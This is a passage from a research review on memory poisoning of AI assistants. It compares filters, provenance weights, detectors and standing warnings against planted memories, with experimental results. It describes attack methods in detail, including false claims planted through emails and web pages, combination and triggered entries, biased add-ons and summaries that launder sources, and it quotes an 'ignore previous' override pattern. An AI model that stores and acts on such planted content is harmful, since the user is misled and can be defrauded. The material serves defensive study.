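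An attacker can also corrupt what the filter learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, added junk messages full of ordinary words to the training data of SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. Because the messages really were junk, the filter learned to associate the ordinary words with junk. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The messages were very long, so they made up much more than 1% of the text.

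The same researchers tried a narrower attack that made the filter hide one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the email, the filter's classification of it changed in 60% of cases, though this took 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. The defence that worked best against the broad attack measured how much each new message reduced the filter's accuracy on mail already received, and excluded the harmful ones from its training data. It caught every attack message and wrongly excluded no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage appeared only when the targeted email arrived.

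Memory filters face a similar delay. *MemPoison* (2026) tests defences for memory-based assistants, including a filter that uses a language model to judge each candidate entry. The model receives the entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of existing memory, but not the later requests that the entry might influence. It would have to judge the claim about ABC Travel Support without knowing that the user will later be stranded at an airport.

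### A junk folder for memory

A spam filter moves a blocked email to a folder, where the user can find it if someone asks why they never replied. The comparison with email fails here because a memory filter usually keeps no copy of a candidate entry it drops, which makes B larger than it needs to be.

Several research designs include a quarantine folder. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a design for groups of assistants that share memories, can allow, rewrite, quarantine or reject an entry. A quarantined entry stays in storage but is inactive. *MemSentry* (2026) is stricter and quarantines everything from an unverified outside source, whatever it contains. It accepts only entries that come from a trusted internal source and have low-risk content of a harmless kind. The rule doesn't depend on recognising deception, so persuasive wording won't get an entry past it. But it also quarantines true information,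 such as an announcement by the user's company of its new travel agency on a website that the assistant hasn't verified.

A quarantine reduces B only if someone looks in it. Nelson and colleagues note that typical users rarely if ever open their spam folder. SpamBayes also has an "unsure" label, and some email programs put those messages in a separate folder that people check occasionally. The researchers warn that a filter which labels everything "unsure" saves its user no time, and neither would an assistant that asks about every entry. The assistant could instead bring up a quarantined entry when it becomes relevant. When the user next asks about a cancelled flight, it could mention that a web page once named an emergency agency and ask whether the user recognises it. Most quarantined entries would never become relevant, so the user would have fewer questions to answer.

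The other difference is the number of examples. Sahami and colleagues could train a personal filter because their user received thousands of messages a year and had sorted them into junk and legitimate. Zaman and Hoque found about nine memory updates per ChatGPT user, and nobody had labelled them as genuine or planted. Even at Hotmail, Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user, so they trained one filter for everyone. A shared filter can learn what planted text tends to look like, but not that a particular user never books through agencies.

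### Detecting what is out of character

Many people expect the profile itself to make up for this, because an assistant that knows its user should notice when something doesn't fit. Security researchers call the general method anomaly detection, which Axelsson describes as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. It can catch attacks nobody has seen before.

Whether a detector based on the profile works depends on how much more often planted entries look unusual than honest ones do. The detector in the worked example flagged 90% of planted entries and 3% of honest ones. If a profile-based detector flagged 50% and 10%, about 0.5% of the flagged entries would be planted, and with the same costs the assistant should accept them all. There are good reasons to expect figures closer to these than to those in the example.

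One reason is that people move, change jobs, fall ill, separate or give up meat. These changes conflict with the profile too, and they are often the most important things an assistant could learn. They also come in groups. Someone who moves to another city for work may change their address, doctor, bank branch and travel agency within a month, and an assistant that asked about each change would send them many questions when they were especially busy.

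A planted entry also needn't contradict anything. *MemPoison* distinguishes filters that look for direct contradictions or unsafe overwriting from those that look for unusual content. If the user has never mentioned an agency for emergencies, the claim about ABC Travel Support passes a check for contradictions. A check for unusual content might catch it. But useful entries are unusual too, since an entry that resembles the rest of the profile adds little, so the assistant can learn less as the check gets stricter.

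An attacker who knows the user can write instructions that fit the user's profile. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal for spam filters to ignore common words and give more weight to words in a person's vocabulary that an attacker is unlikely to guess. The same idea could help an assistant. A booking instruction that mentions the user's usual seat and the name of their assistant at work is harder for a stranger to fake than one that mentions neither. But a relative, a colleague, a supplier or anyone who has read the user's emails may know both details. The profile offers little protection against these attackers, who also have the most reason to target this user in particular.

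Finally, the attacker can change what counts as normal. Axelsson lists as a known weakness of anomaly detection that an intruder can gradually teach the software to treat the intrusion as routine. A profile is vulnerable to the same method because each accepted entry becomes part of the standard for judging the next. For example, an attacker could first plant the unremarkable claim that the user sometimes books outside the company portal, which would make a later entry naming an outside agency less surprising. An attacker can also interfere with honest entries by planting the claim that the user never changes agencies, which may lead the assistant to query or block a real change.

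The standard is harder to move if it relies only on verified parts of the profile. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tests a rule that keeps entries consistent with explicit user confirmations or with the results of completed actions, and quarantines the rest. This prevents unverified entries from being used to support each other. It also makes the user's answers matter more. If a user approves a planted entry by mistake, the entry becomes part of the standard, and the rule may then quarantine the correction. In the cost formulas, L would be higher for an entry that a user has wrongly confirmed than for one that was added unnoticed.

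Out-of-character detection is most useful when the attacker knows nothing about the user and the profile already has an entry on a subject that rarely changes, such as the bank account that receives the user's salary. A mass attack that tries to replace that account will conflict with most users' profiles, and those users can confidently answer a question about it.

### An assistant modelled on one person

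In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern Branwen argues for taking personalisation much further. Gwern thinks that assistants are easy to manipulate because they are built to serve everyone. A general chatbot might receive any instruction from anyone, and almost any of them would be legitimate for some user in some situation. If text in an email asks it to send passwords to a stranger, nothing about the chatbot's identity makes the request absurd.

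Gwern proposes a model trained on one person, the "principal". It would train on the principal's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what they would say, then continue training on new material every day. The principal's values would then be part of the model itself instead of a short profile in its prompt. Such a model would read an instruction in an email without treating it as a command, much as a person reads a phishing message. If the principal had no connection with Russia, the model would have no reason to email their files to a Russian address.

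The model would ask when it was unsure. Gwern suggests running several versions of it and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each answer would become training data, so the principal would never have to answer the same question twice. He expects many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day, and he considers an assistant untrustworthy if it never asks. In the cost formulas, asking less often would keep the total cost of questions down and might also raise r, because people are more likely to think about a question that is rare and difficult.

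Gwern says his argument about resistance to manipulation is speculative. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a first prototype trained on his own writing, and the essay reports no attacks on it. The argument is plausible for instructions that conflict with a person's settled habits or values, but weaker for false facts. Believing that ABC Travel Support handles emergency bookings would not conflict with a sensible employee's habits or values, and a perfect imitation of that employee might believe it for the same reasons the employee would. Gwern doubts that he will be able to recognise every scam a few years from now. A model that shares its principal's judgement could share that weakness, although he expects it to improve as its underlying model does.

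The more basic objection is that the personality comes from inputs, some of which other people write. Gwern's design keeps a permanent log for training, which includes the principal's statements but also "ingested and augmented documents". Emails contain other people's words, and an attacker who gets text into the log could influence the model, as the attackers in Nelson and colleagues' experiments influenced SpamBayes. Gwern also wants the model to reread old material and generate paraphrases, questions and commentary, because models learn facts poorly from a single exposure. The model would rehearse planted claims in the same way as honest ones. A planted claim would also be harder to remove than a false line in a list of memories, because nobody can point to where a trained model stores a belief about travel agencies.

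One answer to this objection is that a person's general character rests on millions of words, so one web page is unlikely to shift it much. The log also records everything in order, so the owner could remove a bad document and retrain if someone had identified it. Gwern plans to add context about each piece of text, such as the message it was replying to, and a model that reliably learned who wrote what could give its principal's words more weight. But he observes that current models have trouble keeping speakers and sources apart. The personalisation he proposes can't provide much security until that problem is solved, and solving it would also help an ordinary assistant with a list of memories.

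### Forcepoint's combined design

In 2026, Faizan proposed a design for Forcepoint that uses risk scores to combine a pre-storage filter with confirmation requests. The assistant records each candidate entry's source, date and risk score, and whether the user has confirmed it. A company wiki counts as a low-risk source, Slack or Teams messages as medium-risk and an unknown web page as high-risk. Depending on the score, the assistant can reject the entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

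Holding every contradiction for the user to settle fits the cost formulas well, because r is usually high and e low when the question is about the user's own arrangements. The points fit less well. Wording such as "from now on" and an unfamiliar contact make it more likely that someone planted the entry, which raises p. A sensitive subject such as payments mainly raises L, the harm done if the entry is false. The cost of accepting an entry is p multiplied by L, but Faizan's scheme adds the points together, so a correct bank detail from the user gets the same extra 20 points as a suspicious one from a stranger's website. Two entries with equal scores may also call for different treatment. An honest change of bank would score 60 because it contradicts an existing entry and concerns a sensitive subject. An advertisement with a new contact and the words "remember this" would also score 60. Asking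 the user would help with the change of bank, but the assistant could block the advertisement without asking.

Faizan also published a short demonstration program that differs from the design. It checks entries when the assistant retrieves them, not before storage, and it neither looks for contradictions nor asks the user questions. It adds 25 points for each of five signals, one of which is that the user hasn't confirmed the entry, and refuses to use any entry that reaches 50. An unconfirmed entry therefore fails if it contains a single word such as "booking", "support" or "contact", which would rule out a legitimate note of a booking reference. If any entry fails, the program discards everything else it has retrieved and sends the user to the official portal. Faizan describes the program as a proof of concept, not production code.

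TechRadar objects that scoring makes poisoning harder for the attacker but changes nothing once an entry gets through, since the assistant still treats what it retrieves as its own experience. Faizan partly addresses this by suggesting that later versions check entries again at retrieval and have a language model examine the doubtful ones. Forcepoint has published no test results for the design, and the article doesn't give the scores that lead to rejection, quarantine or a question. A company that wanted to use the design would have to set those limits with its own data.

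## Experiments with filters that act before storage

Other researchers have built filters similar to Forcepoint's and tested them with attacks. Their experiments estimate the share of planted entries a filter catches and the share of legitimate entries it blocks by mistake, both of which a developer needs for the cost comparison. Most of the researchers measured the first share far more carefully.

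### How each kind of filter decides

The simplest filters flag any text that contains a word or pattern from a list written by a developer. The list in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) includes "ignore previous" and wording that redirects questions about one patient to another. Phrase matching takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it misses attacks whose wording the developer did not anticipate.

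Other filters pass the text to a second model, which may be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model with written instructions. The language model judge in *MemPoison* returns a risk score, a decision and a short reason. Such a judge can recognise a suspicious request in wording that nobody anticipated. However, it has to read the attacker's text, so the text may influence the judge too.

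A trust score combines several judgements and compares the result with a threshold. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a filter of this kind for an assistant that handles email and calendars. A language model rates each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on four fields, and ordinary software then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

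The software stores the entry only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type field is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Origin is 1 for something the user said and 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender.

If the claim about ABC Travel Support arrives in such an email and the model classes it as contact information, its vulnerability score is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, far below the limit. A plain fact scores 0 whoever sent it, so the vulnerability limit can never exclude one. The software could still reject the claim for low usefulness. It does so if the model rates the claim as moderately useful (0.5) and its trust as low (0), which gives a usefulness score of 0.3. If the model rates the claim as essential for future tasks, the usefulness score is at least 0.6 and the software stores it.

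A provenance rule treats an entry according to its source, regardless of its wording, so it needs an accurate record of that source. MemSentry's rule is strict and quarantines everything from an unverified outside source. *MemPoison* tests a milder version that acts at retrieval. This version multiplies each entry's relevance by a weight for its source, such as 0.7 for the user's messages and 0.4 for results from tools, and passes the three highest-scoring entries to the model.

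### Detectors made for prompt injection

Many developers already use detectors for indirect prompt injection, and the easiest defence would be to apply one of them to memory. Dash and colleagues tried this with four detectors. The researchers divided the planted texts into those with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something or a statement repeated many times, and those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. They also retrained or adapted three of the detectors to detect memory poisoning.

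| Detector | Caught, recognisable signs | Caught, ordinary wording | Caught, all planted texts | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 61.6% | 2.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
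| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 47.7% | 5.3% |

PromptArmor, which asks a large general-purpose model to judge each text, did best but still missed more than half of the planted texts that had ordinary wording. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as planted ones, so a developer would be better off without it.

Retraining made PIGuard much better at spotting planted entries written in ordinary wording, but it also made it flag 16 times as many harmless texts. If attackers planted 1 entry in 1,000, about 10% of the entries flagged by the original PIGuard would be planted, compared with less than 1% for the retrained version. If missed attacks and wrongly blocked entries are weighed as in the worked example, a developer would do best to block what the original flags and ignore the retrained version.

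Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap between the two kinds of wording. They wrote each attack in two forms, one as an order and the other as a false statement or polite request. When they asked an OpenAI model to look for prompt injection, following PromptArmor's method, it caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the other texts. DataFilter caught none of either. The OpenAI model seemed to treat an authoritative tone as a sign of an attack, and an attacker can easily change the tone.

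How much the assistant saves may matter more than any of these detectors. Dash and colleagues attacked two assistants that ran on the same model, each with its default settings. HERMES, which saves information readily, stored 64.5% of the false statements presented as ordinary facts, while OpenClaw, which is more selective, stored 8.3%. The researchers conclude that a narrow rule about what an assistant may save is the simplest first defence. OpenClaw probably also saves less information that is true and useful, but the experiment didn't measure this.

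### MINJA and the health-record assistant

Sunil and colleagues point out that MINJA's success rates, over 95% for storage and over 70% for whole attacks, come mostly from tests on an assistant with little in its memory. They repeated the attack on an assistant that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all the staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the assistant answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

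When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then put six legitimate entries into memory before the attack, two of them about the patient in question. The success rate fell to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to 0% with Llama.

The honest entries worked by outranking the planted ones in retrieval. The assistant retrieved the three stored entries whose text most resembled the new question, letter by letter. The planted entries named a second patient, which made them a worse match than honest entries about the first. When the assistant retrieved ten entries instead of three, there was room for the planted ones again, and success rose to 38% and 27%. The study reports that injection success also fell, from 100% to about 27% with GPT-4o-mini. But it attributes this to honest entries outranking planted ones, so the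 figure seems to measure retrieval and not storage.

Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with far more records, to be even harder to attack. That may not hold for a personal assistant. They tested only one pair of patients, and their assistant searched by spelling, whereas many search by meaning. Torres and colleagues filled their assistants' memories with a simulated working week before attacking, and wrote the planted text to resemble requests the user was likely to make. With two of their four models, the assistants retrieved the planted text about 94% of the time.

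### A trust score that failed in both directions

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence for the health-record assistant. A guard model first rates each candidate entry on whether its program code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question and whether its answer is correct. Software then adjusts the rating by checking the answer against the dataset and searching for dangerous code and known attack phrases. It can also rerun the code in isolation. This produces a trust score between 0 and 1, and the assistant stores only entries that score high enough. At retrieval, the assistant lowers each entry's score according to its age and ignores entries whose scores have fallen too low.

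The researchers ran 101 attack queries on each of two models under the same default settings, with each model acting as both assistant and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the trust-scoring step. None scored above 0.4, and the filter rejected all of them, leaving the assistant with an empty memory at the end of the test. Only two of the entries came from the attack queries, so most of the rejected entries were apparently honest.

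With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were planted. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so the check at retrieval couldn't separate the planted entries from the legitimate ones. All 54 planted entries contained the label "Knowledge:", which is on the researchers' own list of suspicious phrases, and the paper doesn't explain how they got past that check.

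Sunil and colleagues conclude that a developer must set the threshold carefully, but that probably wouldn't have helped in their experiments. In both runs, every entry scored either 0.4 or less, or exactly 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have produced the same decisions. One model gave every entry a low score, while the other gave 1.0 to entries that were false. The researchers describe the second result better when they say that the defence filtered for confidence instead of security.

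The score also depended on the right answers, which the researchers took from the dataset. An assistant in everyday use doesn't have these answers. If it could look up the official travel provider in a reliable company directory, it could check the claim about ABC Travel Support, and the guard's output would hardly matter. Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest checking any redirection in patient records against a database that the assistant can't change.

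### A saving policy and a retrieval screen

Torres and colleagues' GhostWriter attack is closer to what a personal assistant faces. The attacker can only send the user an email or a calendar invitation, and can't talk to the assistant. In one example, the attacker falsely announces that a colleague's address has changed. The researchers ran 16 such scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four models.

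Without a defence, the assistants stored the planted content in about 98% of tests, and it changed what they did in about 60%. The memory system ExpeL was the least affected, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, because it treats memories as examples of earlier work rather than as established facts.

The defence, AM-Sentry, has two parts. A saving policy checks each candidate before storage, and a retrieval screen checks stored entries again when the user asks for something. The policy has three levels of strictness. In the mildest, a language model decides whether the information might be useful later. The middle level uses the scoring formula described above. Neither was very effective against the politer attack texts, which were the hardest to detect. With the OpenAI model, the mildest level let in 97% of planted entries and the middle one at least 71%. The middle level's result is roughly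 what one would expect, since little in the formula counts against a false fact.

Under the strictest policy, a model scores each entry on seven questions. The first is whether the entry could do harm by changing the assistant's behaviour, and a score below 0.6 means immediate rejection. The other six cover sensitive information, the source, contradictions, instructions, whether anyone could verify the claim and whether it has a clear use. Software combines the scores into a final score, and entries below 0.4 are rejected. A second model then checks the scores for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the first model.

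This policy let in an average of 15% of planted entries with three of the four models, but 77% with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the long checklist. A developer who runs the filter on a small model to save money could therefore lose most of the protection.

The filter probably depends mostly on the first question. If the email about ABC Travel Support passes that question, the model could give its claim the worst possible marks for its source, for contradicting the profile and for being impossible to verify, and the claim would still pass with a final score of 0.5 if it got full marks on the other three questions. But the first question is hard to apply, because nearly every useful memory changes what an assistant does. An honest email announcing a new travel agency would change the user's bookings just as much as the attacker's email would.

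The retrieval screen removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, give instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It takes the source into account, so an instruction from the user can stay. When the screen was combined with the strictest policy, attacks succeeded in fewer than 12% of tests on average with three models, and in 20% with Llama.

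These are rates for complete attacks, so they should be compared with the 60% without a defence, not the 98%. It isn't clear how much the screen contributed with the three stronger models. If the policy lets in 15% of planted entries and about 60% of those take effect, about 9% of attacks would succeed even without the screen. The screen clearly mattered more with Llama, where the policy stopped few planted entries, and with the two weaker policies.

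The defences hardly changed ordinary performance. Torres and colleagues tested whether the assistants could recall facts from the simulated week and use them in tasks, including facts that had changed, such as a postponed deadline. With A-Mem, the memory system they describe in most detail, the defences lowered the similarity between the assistant's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistants chose email tools about as accurately as before. The models evidently didn't reject every entry that could change behaviour.

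The researchers themselves wrote the week and the questions, and they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who did could write an email that looked internal and harmless, and the researchers' threat model includes colleagues and suppliers who know enough to do so.

### Entries that are harmless when stored

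A filter judges an entry when it is stored, but some planted entries do no harm until later. *MemPoison* measures how much this matters, using 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten models. It divides the cases into three groups. An openly harmful entry is false or dangerous on its own, such as a claim that the company portal has moved to an attacker's website. In a combination attack, several entries look reasonable separately and mislead the assistant only together. For example, one might say that the user's company has two travel providers, another that the second provider handles emergencies, and a third that the second provider is ABC Travel Support. A triggered entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a cancelled flight.

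The table shows how often the assistant's reply matched what the attacker wanted, which is the attack success rate as defined earlier.

| Defence | Openly harmful | Combination | Triggered | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Novelty check | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
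| Source weights at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency, novelty and source weights together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check compares each candidate with trusted memories. It removed about 89% of successful attacks by openly harmful entries, but only 56% of those by combinations and 64% of those by triggered entries. Its formula explains some of the misses:

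risk = 0.45 × shared words + 0.35 × conflicting address + 0.20 × update wording

Software rejects an entry if the risk exceeds 0.58. The second term covers details such as web and email addresses, and the third covers words such as "replace" or "switch". An entry with neither can't score above 0.45, even if it plainly contradicts the profile. The claim about ABC Travel Support names a company but gives no address and doesn't mention a change, so it would always pass the check. But a user who writes "please replace my old email address with this one" is quite likely to trigger it.

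*MemPoison* concludes that filters at storage have a structural blind spot for both combinations and triggered entries. The evidence is stronger for combinations. The language model judge cut the success of triggered entries by 75%, slightly more than for openly harmful ones. A triggered entry usually states its condition, so a model that understands the text can recognize the danger of copying an outsider into every financial report, even if the next report is weeks away. A judge checking one piece of a combination may find nothing harmful, because the harm can depend on pieces that arrive later.

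Source weighting had nearly the opposite effect. It hardly affected openly harmful or triggered entries, but it reduced the success of combinations by two-thirds. A combination works only if all its pieces are among the three entries the assistant retrieves, so ranking one piece lower can break the attack. This is a good reason to use filters and source weights together, and the version that combined them had the lowest rate in every column.

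Averaged over the filters that act at storage, about 40% of openly harmful entries never got into memory, and about 26% got in and changed the assistant's reply. For triggered entries, 47% changed the reply. Many combination attacks failed only because the assistant didn't retrieve all the pieces. When it did, about 84% succeeded. Removing the planted entries afterwards corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted replies, depending on the group, so cleaning a profile is worthwhile for anyone who can find them.

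*MemPoison* also tests the health-record defences more fairly than their designers did. Its version of the trust-based filter, which has no access to correct answers, reduced attack success from 62.6% to 27.3%. A filter based on Sunil and colleagues' check of incoming text, for which they published no results, reduced it to 30.8%. Both filters did worse than simply asking a language model to judge each entry.

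Filtering out statistically unusual text did worst. It left attack success at 58.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%. Useful memories often contain web addresses, settings and snippets of code, which score as unusual, while planted text is usually fluent.

The other defences barely affected accuracy on ordinary tasks, but these tests didn't measure how often the consistency and novelty checks block honest updates, because both checks let the honest background information into memory without examining it. For filters with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of honest entries, which allows a false alarm rate of about 15%. If 1 entry in 1,000 were planted, such a filter would block about 150 honest entries for every planted one, even if it caught every planted entry.

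As a control, the researchers tested a filter that rejected every new entry. Attack success fell to 3.7%, lower than with any real defence in the table. But when a question depended on a genuine update, the assistant answered correctly only 2.2% of the time.

### Opinions instead of instructions

Some manipulation contains no instructions and no false claims that could be checked. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) studied an assistant that reads social media every day and summarises it for its user. The attacker posts comments that favour a brand, a politician or a rumour, and publishes an add-on for summarising social media, which the user installs. The add-on picks out the attacker's comments and has the assistant record them as things it noticed during its daily reading.

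A language model that checked the comments for hidden instructions flagged 7 of 7,000. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to each comment, the same filter flagged all 7,000. The filter worked as designed, since an opinion about a car isn't an instruction. A filter for statistically unusual text flagged none in either version.

Once the comments were in memory, an average of 97.9% of answers across six models leaned the way the attacker wanted, compared with 17.9% when memory was clean. With the more capable GPT-5.5, the share rose from 41.8% to 91.0%.

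However, the result depends heavily on the add-on. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an ordinary summary of the same feeds, without the attacker's method of selecting and recording comments. Between 3% and 22% of its answers matched the attacker's view, depending on the subject. On three of the four subjects, that was no higher than with a clean memory, because the attacker's comments got lost among everyone else's. The study therefore shows that someone who controls which comments the assistant keeps can gradually change its opinions without using any wording that a filter for instructions would recognise, but it doesn't show that a stranger can do so just by posting online.

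The model's prior knowledge also mattered. Seo and colleagues planted support for well-known conspiracy theories about historical events, and only 28% of answers adopted it. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. A model's training data contains a great deal about famous events and probably nothing about ABC Travel Support. The model would be unlikely to reject a planted claim about a small company or about the user's own life.

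The researchers then tried a filter at the point of storage. A language model checked each new memory record for one-sided content that could influence the user's decisions. It caught 82.1% of the planted records and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones. The earlier filter, which looked for instructions, caught 7 in 7,000. The improvement probably comes mostly from looking for bias instead.

The new question could also block opinions that people want their assistant to remember. A friend's restaurant recommendation, for example, is one-sided and could influence a decision. The filter was weakest on politics, where it caught 63.0%, and advertising, at 69.3%. Advertising is the use of memory poisoning that Microsoft has found in practice.

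### When a summary hides the source

Provenance rules should work better on opinions and plausible facts, because they don't depend on the wording. But they stop working if the assistant loses track of the source, which easily happens when it condenses a long conversation. According to Dash and colleagues, the instructions for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a sentence from a web page can end up in a summary of the user's own conversation.

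Repeating a claim makes it more likely to get into memory through summarising, because the model treats a statement that appears several times as important. In Dash and colleagues' tests, repeated claims got into memory this way in 45% of attempts on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES. HERMES condenses its memory when it reaches only 2,200 characters, so an attacker can easily trigger this step.

In *MemPoison*, a tool result, such as the text of a web page, has a source weight of 0.4. A summary of the whole session has a weight of 0.9, even though it may include the same text. Once the claim about ABC Travel Support is in the summary, it counts for more than something the user typed, which has a weight of 0.7. The consistency and novelty checks don't catch the claim, because session summaries are exempt from them.

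Condensing can also remove an attack. In Torres and colleagues' experiments, only the two memory systems that rewrote the planted content first stored less than 100% of it. In *MemPoison*, too, memory systems that split text into facts or summarised it were less vulnerable than one that kept it whole. Summarising therefore lets fewer planted claims into memory, but it makes those that get through seem more trustworthy.

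Chen and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which the same information gains authority each time the assistant reuses it. Something the assistant read becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a fixed step in how it does a task. Each change can seem reasonable, and a filter that checked the original text does not check the later versions. For example, a harmless note that a web page once mentioned ABC Travel Support can become a saved procedure for cancelled flights that begins by calling the agency. That procedure can do harm, and the assistant may have written it without reading any new outside content.

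Dash and colleagues recommend that assistants distinguish trusted from untrusted content when they summarise, and record the source of each stored entry. A cautious developer could give every summary the weight of its least trusted source. This would stop a web page from gaining authority, but a single page would then reduce the weight of everything the user said in a long conversation. Summarising the user's statements separately would avoid this, if the assistant can still tell which statements were the user's.

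## Experiments in which the assistant checks itself

The assistant, unlike a filter, sees both the original page and, later, the request that a stored entry affects. Several research groups have therefore had the assistant, or part of it, look for the deception. They use terms like "self-reflection" for quite different techniques, and results for one technique are weak evidence about the others.

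### Four techniques with one name

A standing instruction is text that the developer adds to every conversation, telling the assistant to distrust what it reads in documents. It is easy to add, but the model has to follow it even when the attacker's text contains the opposite instruction.

A second pass examines retrieved memories and removes the doubtful ones before the assistant answers. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) includes such a pass as a baseline, in which GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the retrieved memories and returns a cleaned set. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen also works this way.

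In a comparison of reasoning, the assistant compares what each retrieved memory would lead it to do, rather than how the memories are worded. It treats a memory as suspect if it would lead to a different action than the others.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It doesn't require the model to state a judgment, which could be wrong.

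In the travel example, a standing instruction or a probe could catch the problem when the assistant opens the weather page, while a second pass or a comparison of reasoning could catch it a month later, when the user's flight falls through.

### Telling the assistant to distrust documents

Pulipaka and colleagues tested standing instructions in detail. They built 700 pairs, each with a realistic document (such as a news article, patent or legal filing) and a false memory about the user. The false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or characteristics in 500 pairs, and what the assistant should do with its tools in the other 200. A simulated user asked an ordinary question about the document.

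An automated search found the wording for the planted text. One model generated versions, and another explained why some had failed. The search produced a single template that works with any document and any false memory.

With no defence, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of the false tool instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 64.2% and 6.5%. When a separate memory manager decided what to keep, GPT-5.5's rate for preferences and beliefs fell to 75.0% and Claude's to 13.6%, because the planted text had to get past two models. A cruder attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model nearly safe.

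Many of the stored entries also affected later conversations. When the later request was on a related subject, the false preferences and beliefs changed 41% to 74% of conversations, depending on which of five models the researchers used. These attack success rates count all attempts, including those in which the assistant stored nothing. On unrelated subjects, the rate was at most 1%.

The researchers then tried four defences that change only the text the model receives:

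- a plain warning, which tells the assistant to treat instructions in documents as data and not to update memory from a document unless the user confirms it;
- an optimised warning, which a program rewrote many times using feedback on attacks that got through and honest requests that the warning blocked;
- markers, which label the start and end of the document as untrusted and add a reminder after it;
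- the plain warning together with the markers.

The table shows the share of false preferences and beliefs that each assistant stored. The second figure in each cell is for an adaptive attack, in which the researchers repeated their search with the defence in place.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
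| Plain warning | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Optimised warning | 0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
| Warning and markers | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

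No defence worked on all six models. The same few lines of warning stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.5. The optimised warning came closest to working on all six against the original attack, but the adaptive attack got past it on Kimi in almost two-thirds of attempts. The program had used Kimi's previous version as one of two models for writing that warning, so a developer can't assume that tuning a warning on a model will protect that model.

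The adaptive figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. In several cases the revised text did worse than the original. With the plain warning on Claude, for example, the original succeeded 21.0% of the time and the revised text 6.6%. An attacker would keep whichever text worked better and go on searching.

How much a model stores also depends on the product around it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool roughly as ChatGPT does, but less when they copied the arrangement in Claude or Gemini. A published rate therefore describes a model in one particular setting.

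### What the best warning gives up

The researchers checked whether their two warnings interfered with normal use by giving each model 70 direct requests of the form "Please remember this about me". The models saved something in 99.9% of cases, and the saved entry matched the request in 95.1%.

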